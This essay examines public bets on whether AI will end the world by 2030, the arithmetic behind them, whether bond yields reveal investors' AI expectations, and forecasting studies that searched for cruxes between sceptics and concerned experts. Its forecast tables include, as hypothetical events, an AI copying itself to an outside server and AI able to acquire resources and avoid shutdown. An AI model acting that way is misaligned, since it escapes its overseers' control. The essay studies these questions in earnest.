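At the start of 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky set the terms, which appear in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, even if an AI has taken control of everything else. If people seem to be alive, neither man may argue that they are living in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them. Caplan also wins if somebody in full control of an AI uses it to end the world on purpose, but he couldn't collect, so he would have been happy to cover every cause of extinction at the same odds.

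The debt passes to heirs on both sides, but Yudkowsky's heir owes the money only after inheriting more than $200 from him. Yudkowsky also asked Caplan to announce that he strongly preferred the world not to end. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky said he was trying to exploit this record to save humanity.

In 2024 Grilo made a much larger bet with Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns against AI development. Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. As Grilo (2024) explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, in January 2028.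 Grilo can have it sent to an organisation of his choice and currently favours The Humane League, an animal charity. He had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He wanted to raise more money for animals, so he looked for somebody very worried about AI to bet with.

Caplan found no one else to take his own bet until Colbourn accepted it in 2026. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030. He notes that he would double his money in under four years, compared with about 13 in the bet with Yudkowsky. He also thinks that anyone who fears AI should prefer the new bet, because AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

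### The arithmetic

In each bet the pessimist pays back double in real terms, so the bet is a loan whose interest rate depends only on its length. The rate is 5.5% a year over 13 years, and 21% a year over three years and eight months.

| Optimist | Pessimist | Pays now | Gets back | Deadline | Real yearly rate | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | Start of 2030 | 5.5% | 6% |
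| Grilo | Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan | Colbourn | $250 | $500 | Start of 2030 | 19–21% | About 40% |

The last column assumes that the pessimist can earn a real return of 5% a year elsewhere. Suppose he receives 1 now and owes 2 after *T* years, and his savings grow at a rate *r*. If he were certain to owe the debt, he would need to set aside 2/(1 + *r*)^*T* today to cover it. If the chance of doom is *p*, he will owe the money only with probability 1 − *p*, so the debt costs him 2(1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T* on average. He gains if that is less than 1, so *p* must be greater than 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T*/2.

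For Grilo's bet, 1.05 to the power of 3.67 is about 1.20, and half of that is 0.60, so Colbourn breaks even at a 40% chance of doom. For the 2017 bet, 1.05 to the power of 13 is about 1.89, so Yudkowsky breaks even at a 6% chance. Over 13 years, the break-even chance depends heavily on the return. If Yudkowsky could earn only 1% a year, he would need a 43% chance of doom to break even. If he could earn 10%, he would profit even if humanity survived, because $100 would grow to $345 before he had to pay back $200.

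Caplan called his first bet primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could turn $100 into $200 without betting against Yudkowsky. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still vastly more likely than doom.

Grilo did the same calculation for his side of the bet. He invests in a global share fund and assumed a long-run real return of 5% a year. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by January 2028, so he needed at least a 60% chance of getting his €20,000. He expected to realise about 90% of the potential benefit. The two men's thresholds add up to 100%, as in any bet, because Grilo gains on average if the chance of repayment is above 60% and Colbourn gains if it is below.

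Colbourn was close to the line. He told readers that he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting another five years. If the risk is the same each year, that works out at a 40% chance of doom by the end of 2027, which is just where he breaks even. (He would have preferred a five-year bet, and agreed to a shorter one because he wanted the first bet of this size to go ahead.)

### Does the pessimist gain anything?

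The formula treats the debt as an average, but Colbourn will owe either €20,000 or nothing. To be sure of having €20,000, he would need to set aside about €16,700 in 2024 at a 5% return, which is €6,700 more than he got from Grilo. He would then have less money to use before 2028 than if he had never bet. He would never benefit from the reserve, since it would go to Grilo unless doom came first. Yudkowsky made this objection in a reader discussion of Colbourn's bet. It also applies to his own bet, since he would have had to set aside $106 to be sure of repaying Caplan, slightly more than Caplan had paid him.

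Colbourn answered that he meant to keep about half of his investments for more than five years anyway, in case humanity survived, so that money could serve as the reserve at no extra cost. A reader pointed out that he could have given PauseAI €10,000 of it and skipped the bet. But Colbourn expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by the deadline if humanity survived, so he didn't want to sell them. This makes sense, but an investor who expects to double his money in real terms would come out ahead at Grilo's rate even if there were no chance of doom.

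Readers also asked why Colbourn didn't borrow the money. One thought he could borrow €10,000 for four years and repay about €15,000, which is less than 11% a year. Extinction would cancel a bank loan as well as the bet, so a pessimist is better off with whichever is cheaper, however likely doom is. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral if the lending system failed. Grilo advised borrowing from the cheapest lender first and starting to bet once further loans cost as much as the bets.

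Caplan turned this into a challenge to pessimists in general. He had never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and he thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. That conclusion is too quick, because someone who puts the probability of doom at 50% still has a 50% chance of having to repay the debt, and lenders only lend what they expect to get back. A modest loan at a good rate would still make sense, but few pessimists seem to have mentioned taking one.

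The chance of doom matters even less to an optimist who would otherwise have saved the money. Suppose Caplan can either lend Colbourn $250 or put it into shares. If humanity dies out, he loses the money either way. If humanity survives, he earns about 20% a year from Colbourn or perhaps 5% from shares. He should make the bet if he trusts Colbourn, whether he puts the chance of doom at zero or at 30%. That chance would matter to him only if he might otherwise have enjoyed spending the $250 before the end.

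Robin Hanson had made a similar point years earlier about a market that Yudkowsky proposed. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who expects the apocalypse in 2030 would pay an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020 to someone who expects it in 2020. The person who received the gold would then pay back two ounces a year for the next ten years, which amounts to 7.2% annual interest. Hanson said that such bets would just reproduce interest rates, which reflect both people's impatience and their beliefs about whether anyone will have to repay, and that the two would be hard to separate. Yudkowsky added a note to his proposal saying that Hanson had shown why it wouldn't work.

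### Will the pessimist pay?

A person who is sure of doom has little reason to save for a debt due afterwards. Only the optimist pays early, so the optimist bears all the risk that the other side won't pay. One reader of Grilo's post argued that Colbourn might also have good motives for not paying, because if he still thought in 2028 that humanity was probably doomed, he could do more good by spending €20,000 on preventing it than by keeping his word. The reader thought nobody could rationally accept such a bet in good faith.

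Colbourn disagreed. He put the chance of doom at about 60%, not near certainty, and said that people who sacrifice the common good for short-term gain had created the danger. He wrote that only "an immoral sociopath" would ignore the disgrace of not paying. Grilo had considered that Colbourn might keep the money to fight AI risk, but he expected late 2027 to look about as risky as 2024, in which case Colbourn would be no more desperate than before.

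Grilo had a large margin for error, because he needed only a 60% chance of payment. Caplan's margin in 2017 was much smaller if he could have earned 5% a year in shares, because he would then have needed to be 94% sure that Yudkowsky or an heir would pay in 2030. At a safe return of 1%, he would have needed to be 57% sure.

### Advocacy and survivors

Colbourn said he made the bet mainly to signal how worried he was. He would count it as a win if its publicity led even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He also thought that a given sum would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028. On that view, he gains from the bet even if there is no chance of doom before the deadline, so we can't infer his beliefs from the 40% threshold. One reader disliked people presenting a financially poor bet as a test of belief when they mainly want publicity for a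 cause, but gave Colbourn credit for being open about his motive.

Colbourn acknowledged that the bet was weaker as a signal because nearly everyone who offered to bet against him belonged to the effective altruism movement and already took AI risk fairly seriously. He would have preferred an opponent who thought AI risk was nonsense, which may be why he later accepted Caplan's terms for only $250.

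A pessimist who bets on the end of the world can't get credit for being right, because nobody would be left to give it. Suppose one person on each of a hundred identical planets makes Yudkowsky's bet, and everyone dies on 55 of them. People on the other 45 will read that the pessimist lost, and nobody anywhere will read that one won. A bet of this kind therefore can't spoil Caplan's perfect record, and a pessimist who makes one will lose either his reputation or his life. He may still think it worthwhile if it makes people more worried before the deadline, when there is time to act, and less worried only after it has passed.

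### Proposed repairs

Collateral would protect the optimist without forcing the pessimist to keep cash idle. Colbourn owned a house that he could keep renting out while it backed a bet, and one reader offered up to $10,000 if an asset like that secured the debt. But Colbourn had heard from somebody who consulted a lawyer that a court wouldn't enforce the contract. A court might treat it as gambling, or as a mortgage that broke lending rules. He also looked at contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, but these would have to hold much more than the debt in case cryptocurrency prices crashed, so the pessimist's money would again sit idle.

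Paying in instalments would let a pessimist with a steady job repay from his salary instead of his savings. The optimist would also find out early if the pessimist stopped paying. Instalments would be less help to someone like Colbourn, who lives mainly on investments and irregular rent.

Grilo and Colbourn made their payments as donations, which doesn't secure the debt, but Colbourn thought it made trust easier. Grilo was more confident of repayment because Colbourn had an altruistic reason for betting, and Grilo could avoid losing about 10% of the money in tax by having it sent straight to a charity. In March 2025 a user of the same forum posted a legal template for a conditional gift deed, as an alternative to wagers on AI doom. Such a deed is a formal promise to give money if a stated condition holds, for example that people are still alive on a certain date. It may be easier to enforce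 than an informal bet, but it can't recover money that the pessimist has already spent.

Others would bet on earlier events instead of extinction. One forum user suggested warning signs, such as an AI that escapes and operates independently by 2030. Both sides would probably be alive to settle, but a pessimist who expects no warning, as Yudkowsky does, could lose every such bet and still be right about extinction.

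Another proposal is for pessimists to bet that governments will pass protective laws, such as a moratorium on new data centres. They would win in worlds where humanity has a better chance and money is still useful, and lose in worlds where they expect to die soon. Suppose a prediction market gives a moratorium a 10% chance, so a winning $100 bet earns a $900 profit. If a pessimist values money twice as much in a world with a moratorium as in one without, he breaks even if the chance of a moratorium is 5.3%. He might therefore bet on a moratorium even if he thinks it less likely than other traders do, and outsiders would misread his bet as confidence that it will pass. A reader added that the $100 would also reward anyone who bet against the law and was able to block it.

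### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

A government bond is a similar loan on a much larger scale. Investors lend money now and get it back with interest only if both they and the government are still around. In January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued that long-term interest rates therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. If people expected to die soon, they would have little reason to save, and if they expected AI to make them rich soon, they would also save less because they would need the money more now than later. In both cases borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

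Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule, *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is expected growth, *σ* is how strongly people want to keep their spending steady over time, and *ρ* is how much they discount the future, which includes the chance of dying. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the rate from 3% to 31%. Chow and colleagues imagine a borrower who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If he borrows $10 at no interest, he expects to repay $5 on average. He would want to borrow until the rate reached 100%.

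They then put forecasts of transformative AI into a model in which the AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises economic growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years. Anyone who thought the investors were wrong could borrow cheaply, for instance to pay for AI safety work, or bet against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. Paul Christiano had written that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. A fund of bonds with an average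 duration of 20 years would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points.

The model predicts nearly the same rate whether people hope for AI or fear it. Raising the chance that the AI kills everyone from 0 to 100% moves the predicted rate from 5.8% to 6.3%. Share prices are even harder to interpret. In the academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), fear of extinction lowers share prices. Hope of fast growth may raise or lower them, because companies would earn more but higher interest rates would reduce what those future earnings are worth today.

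The evidence for a link between growth and real rates is fairly good. Chow and colleagues found the link in inflation-linked bonds from four countries and in inflation surveys covering 89 countries. They found essentially no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die young, but they are far from showing that bond traders price in the risk of extinction.

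### Who would make the trade?

A trader who bets against bonds profits only if other people come to share his fears while there is still time to spend the money. If doom arrives without warning, he gains nothing. He could spend more in the meantime, but it might take tens of millions of people doing the same to affect world interest rates. A commenter under *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, added that no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%. Analysts compare one share with another because their clients can profit from that. Chow and colleagues had already argued that this defence requires both a very sudden takeoff and unusually inattentive investors. They added that borrowing to spend now makes sense for a pessimist whether or not other investors ever come to agree with him.

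Other economists doubt that expectations of fast growth must raise rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that growth also brings better products. If a dollar will buy much more interesting things in 2040 than it does now, people may want to save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which households differ in how they gain or lose from AI. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. But Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that wealthier households will control more of the AI labour, and finds that rates rise substantially before transformative AI arrives. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on who expects to own the AI, which the simple Ramsey rule leaves out.

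### Yields since 2023

Real interest rates have risen a good deal since the argument first appeared. The American 30-year real yield reached about 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.92% on November 16 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%*, 2026). The 2023 model would predict a rise in the 30-year rate from 1.6% to 3% if investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it slightly more than a 20% chance of arriving by 2043.

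The rise in long-term yields also has more ordinary explanations. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, already double their total for 2025, and the American government was heading for a deficit of about 6% of GDP. Corporate and government borrowing compete for the same savings. A Reuters columnist thought bond investors might at last be taking account of AI spending and the productivity it could bring. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government debt instead. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term yields hardly moved, although they should have dropped if AI had been holding them up. That was only one week, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole rise to AI.

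Halperin hasn't changed his mind. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he said a 30-year real rate of 2.75% was the highest in 20 years or more but far below what investors would demand if they expected growth of 30%. He attributed the rise mostly to central banks fighting inflation. He also admitted that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates, so rates are little help in settling the disagreement between economists such as Moll, who expect growth of about 5%, and those who expect less.

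Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI by studying how yields moved around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for general AI. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts instead that good news about AI progress will raise yields.

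Under a standard economic model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 points. If those effects added up, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests instead that investors expect AI to strengthen the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and lower yields even as growth rises. The pattern also may not hold for all AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the release of models that anyone can download. With those included, the overall effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

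Interest rates can therefore rule out only quite extreme expectations. If investors in general shared Colbourn's estimate of a 50% chance of extinction within five years, the simple theory implies that they would demand about 15% a year just to make up for the risk that nobody would be alive to spend the money. They are accepting about 3%. But a 1% chance of extinction each year would add only about one percentage point to the rate, and nobody could reliably distinguish that from the effects of deficits, inflation policy and the cost of building data centres.

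## Does betting bring out the disagreement that matters?

Betting is good at bringing out disagreements about the next few years, but the most important disagreement about AI is often about what happens later. Defenders of betting say that a bet shows what people really believe, and that negotiating one leads them to the crux, the claim their larger disagreement depends on. A small bet does give a rough idea of what someone thinks about the event it covers. But people who disagree enormously about the danger of AI can expect almost the same things to happen before 2030. They may then find nothing to bet on, or bet on something that wouldn't change either side's mind.

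### Measuring belief with money

In a 1926 essay, *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey looked for a way to measure how strongly people believe things. He wrote that the old-established way was to offer someone a bet and find the lowest odds they would accept. He thought this was fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and the offer itself may change the person's opinion. The odds people accept depend on what they want as well as what they believe, and Ramsey compared the problem to separating two forces that act together.

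Ramsey's solution was to start by measuring how much a person wants each outcome. Suppose a translator would be equally happy with a prize she values at 3 or with a gamble that gives her a prize worth 10 if AI passes a certain test and nothing if it fails. Her degree of belief that AI will pass must be 3/10. In general, if the sure prize is worth *a* and the gamble gives her *b* if AI passes and *c* if it fails, her degree of belief is (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). Ramsey worked out the values from gambles on events that the person considers as likely as not and doesn't care about in themselves, such as, for most people, a coin landing heads. Values measured this way already account for risk aversion. But a prize of money must also be worth the same to the translator whether or not AI passes the test, and it won't be if the test is whether AI can do her job.

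Risk aversion matters little in most AI bets because the stakes are small. Assume again that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. A person with $50,000 who bets $100 at even odds needs a 50.05% chance of winning to make the bet worthwhile. If she bets $25,000, she needs a 63% chance.

Even a small bet can misrepresent someone's beliefs if money would be worth more to them under one outcome than the other, as with the pessimists who might bet on a data-centre moratorium. Suppose the translator sees a 30% chance that AI will end her career by 2030, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it did. That doubles the weight she gives to winning, so her break-even odds are 60 to 70 instead of 30 to 70, an implied probability of 46%. An outsider who sees her bet on losing her career at 45% will think she is much more pessimistic than she is.

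A bet can be a form of insurance, so it may not show what the bettor believes. The economics blogger Noah Smith made this objection in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He liked the idea that economists should bet on their theories, but he said that most people, often including himself, mistakenly judge the risk of a single asset instead of a whole portfolio. A bet is also an asset, and someone may want it because it pays when everything else goes badly. *Bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs*, a LessWrong discussion of Smith's argument, mentions that the physicist Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes. Hawking had spent years studying them and expected to lose. If they turned out not to exist, he would at least have the consolation of winning four years of the magazine *Private Eye*.

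In *Some points on betting*, Dourado reported that everyone in the debate accepted Smith's point, and that much of anyone's portfolio consists of things they can't trade. For people who bet in public, one of these is their reputation. Suppose a pundit bets $100 at even odds, a public loss would hurt him as much as losing another $400, and a win would please him as much as gaining another $100. He needs about a 71% chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. Somebody who wants publicity for a cause, as Greg Colbourn did, may accept a bet he expects to lose. Raising the stakes makes these motives matter less but risk aversion matter more.

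Ramsey's remark that an offer may change someone's opinion also applies to adverse selection. Suppose the translator thinks an event is 70% likely, and a stranger offers to bet against it. Suppose also that half of all strangers know the answer and offer only when they are sure to win, while the other half always offer. An offer is then twice as likely if the event won't happen as if it will, so her estimate should fall from 70% to 54%. She may therefore have been sincere when she said 70%, even if she refuses a bet that is worth taking only when the event is at least 60% likely.

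LessWrong's page on betting recommends that people generally either accept a bet or change their beliefs until it no longer looks profitable, with exceptions such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. The translator follows this rule when she lowers her estimate to 54%. But the rule would mislead someone who refuses a bet out of concern for their reputation, because their refusal gives them no reason to change their beliefs.

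### Cowen's complaints and Caplan's replies

The best-known argument about what bets reveal followed a $10 bet. In 2013 Bryan Caplan bet Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok, that American unemployment would fall below 5% at some point in the next 20 years. If it did, Cowen would immediately owe $10. Otherwise, Caplan would owe $1 on September 1, 2033. Cowen probably didn't take the bet for the money. To break even, he needed a 91% chance of winning, or 94% if he allowed for 4% interest and assumed that a loss would come after about ten years.

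The unemployment rate fell to 4.9% in January 2016. Caplan (2016), in *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler*, praised Cowen's courage in betting but called his extreme confidence "extremely out of place". *Yes, the cyclicalists really won the bet* (2016) recounts Cowen's reply that the share of the population in work had barely moved. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall when people give up looking. The economist Paul Krugman thought the result supported the view that the recession had caused most of the unemployment. Cowen wasn't persuaded and cited research on deeper problems in the labour market.

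He called the episode a good example of what is wrong with betting on ideas. He complained that bets lock people into positions, make them root for one outcome and turn the result into a question of who has higher status. In a passage that Bet On It quotes, he added that the winner's "celebratory mindset" lowers the quality of discussion and introspection.

Caplan replied that bets lock people in only by making them state their positions clearly. Several of the AI bets support him. Matthew Barnett changed his mind and conceded long before his deadline, and Caplan immediately said that GPT-4 had surprised him. A bettor who changes his mind can also offset his bet by taking the other side with somebody else. But Caplan's two years of worrying about his perfect record suggest that Cowen had a point about status.

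Caplan also asked why it matters which outcome people root for, unless they have the power to change it for the worse. Some people who bet on AI have some power over the result. Tamay Besiroglu was running a company that helps train AI when he bet that AI would soon write excellent mathematics papers. His $250 stake was far too small to affect how he ran the company, but a much larger bet between senior people at rival laboratories would be more worrying.

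Cowen also raised a broader objection, which Caplan calls the "nuclear option" in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*. He asked why someone who can predict unemployment so well doesn't own a successful hedge fund, or at least mortgage their house to buy shares. This demands too much, since unemployment may fall just as someone predicted while share prices stay flat because investors expected the fall too. Someone could be excellent at forecasting AI benchmarks and still not know which company will profit.

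In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan replied to Smith that if portfolios reveal beliefs, Smith and Cowen should be able to tell what a stranger believes from the stranger's investments, which nobody can do. He noted that Cowen changes his mind many times a day but had kept the same simple financial strategy for years. Most people treat each decision separately, so when they bet on inflation, they ignore the rest of their finances. Caplan conceded that portfolio theory probably works tolerably well for sophisticated investors.

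Caplan is probably right about most people, but those who bet on AI are unusually likely to treat a bet as a financial decision. Barnett tied his winnings to a share index, Vasco Grilo calculated his return on an end-of-world bet, and Thomas Kwa turned down a bet because he expected better odds from financial markets. Still, a $100 bet is too small to insure anyone's career, and for small bets, reputation and publicity are more serious problems than hedging. An outsider can usually learn more from the probabilities that the bettors publish than from the bet itself. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published theirs, whereas Gary Marcus warned readers not to infer his from the odds.

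### Nothing to bet on

Even if people bet exactly as they believe, they may not disagree about anything that will happen soon. Suppose Mira thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction this century, and Leo thinks the chance is 1%. Both think there is an 80% chance that AI will far surpass people by 2060, but Mira thinks such AI would have a 1 in 2 chance of causing a catastrophe, and Leo thinks the chance would be 1 in 80. They look for a bet that can be settled in the next three years.

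| Event by the end of 2029 | Mira | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes a six-month software project alone | 80% | 75% |
| The American economy grows by more than 4% in some year | 15% | 12% |
| A laboratory reports that a model copied itself to an outside server | 30% | 25% |
| Congress requires safety tests before release | 35% | 35% |
| An accident caused by AI kills more than 100 people | 6% | 5% |

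Mira's and Leo's probabilities differ by at most five percentage points on any of the five events. With a $100 pot, their expected profits on the best bet add up to $5, which is hardly worth the work of writing the terms. If the events are independent, all five happening would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 to 1 in Mira's favour, and they probably won't all happen. If Mira's probabilities are right, the five results will provide, on average, about a fortieth of a bit of evidence in her favour. She and Leo would need around 190 bets like these before she could expect one bit.

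Their whole disagreement is about what AI will do once it far surpasses people, and nobody can observe that before such AI exists. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty when they searched for a bet. Yudkowsky compared requests for early predictions to asking somebody in the time of *Homo erectus* how humans would affect global warming. The comparison is fair if intelligence has little effect on the world until it passes some threshold. It also implies that several years of ordinary progress can't count for or against his view.

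A bet cannot settle some disagreements, because no event would show who was right. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario "AI 2027", called for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed to slow research, force laboratories to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. Suppose two people agree on how much this would reduce the risk of extinction and how many medical discoveries it would postpone. They may still disagree about the delay, because one gives more weight to future generations and the other to people who are ill now.

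They could try a conditional bet, which they call off unless a certain policy goes ahead. For example, they might bet on whether AI will cause fewer serious accidents in the two years after Congress requires safety tests. But Congress may act because AI has become more dangerous, so accidents could rise even if the tests help. A conditional bet measures what tends to accompany a policy, which may be very different from what the policy causes.

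### An organised search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough attempt to find cruxes about AI risk, as a follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Most of the concerned group came through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or from the wider effective altruism movement.

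The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of the most promising and spent about an hour on each of four others, one of which covered the period to 2070.

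For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if it happened. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The researchers then calculated the implied probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. The table gives the median answers to four of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
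|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI share human goals | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

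The question about testing would make a good bet. The groups are 70 percentage points apart, so a $100 pot would give the two sides $70 of expected profit between them. But the median participant in each group said the result wouldn't change their view of AI risk at all. The groups can't bet on the question about a theoretical solution because they give it the same probability, yet if it happened, the concerned group would lose nearly all its concern. People can bet on an event if they disagree about whether it will happen, but it is a crux only if it also matters to their views on the larger question. The event that makes the best bet may therefore not be a crux.

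The strongest crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, would find such abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR finds the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, widening the gap between them. If it doesn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. On average, the answer should narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or 5%.

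Yael expected the answer to change her estimate by almost five points on average, up or down. By the same calculation, Christiano expected the Olympiad result to change his estimate of a hard takeoff by about three points. So for one side, the organised search found a question at least as informative as an improvised bet. The researchers found that at least half the people in each group had a question that would tell them 5 to 10% of what they could learn from a perfect crystal ball. These weren't always the same questions, and the researchers didn't ask what would happen if several surprising events came together.

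The two groups largely disagreed about whose opinion should count. Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers, including Christiano, halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would lower its own estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why he should follow them later.

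William MacAskill and Benjamin Moll's bet could settle whether growth takes off without settling how worried either side should be about AI. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But when the researchers asked what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe, ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such an economy would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of danger.

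Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI after GPT-4 came out. So the arguments themselves accounted for only part of these small changes.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this, since both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would probably exceed human thinking in nearly all economically important work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They differed over what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar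 chances (40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics) of AI causing at least one very bad outcome within the next thousand years, from extinction to a large fall in human well-being. A question that resolves by 2030 can't do much to test whether AI will displace humans around 2045 or around 2450.

This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, so people with less settled views might move more. The concerned group's estimates had also come from a community that talks about AI risk a great deal. But the earlier and larger tournament, with 169 people, gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What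 did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had expected Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Neither group had a record of accuracy on AI that should have persuaded the other to defer to it about extinction.

### Two days without a disagreement

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, describes AI research automating itself and quickly leading to superintelligence. "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both were widely read. That July, people from both sides tried a less formal search, spending two days at a workshop looking for near-term disagreements that they felt strongly about. They found none, which surprised all of them.

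After the failure, they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with 11 points of agreement. They all thought AI might beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025. They also agreed that companies should be more open about safety, that outsiders should audit their models, and that nobody should let current AI control critical systems.

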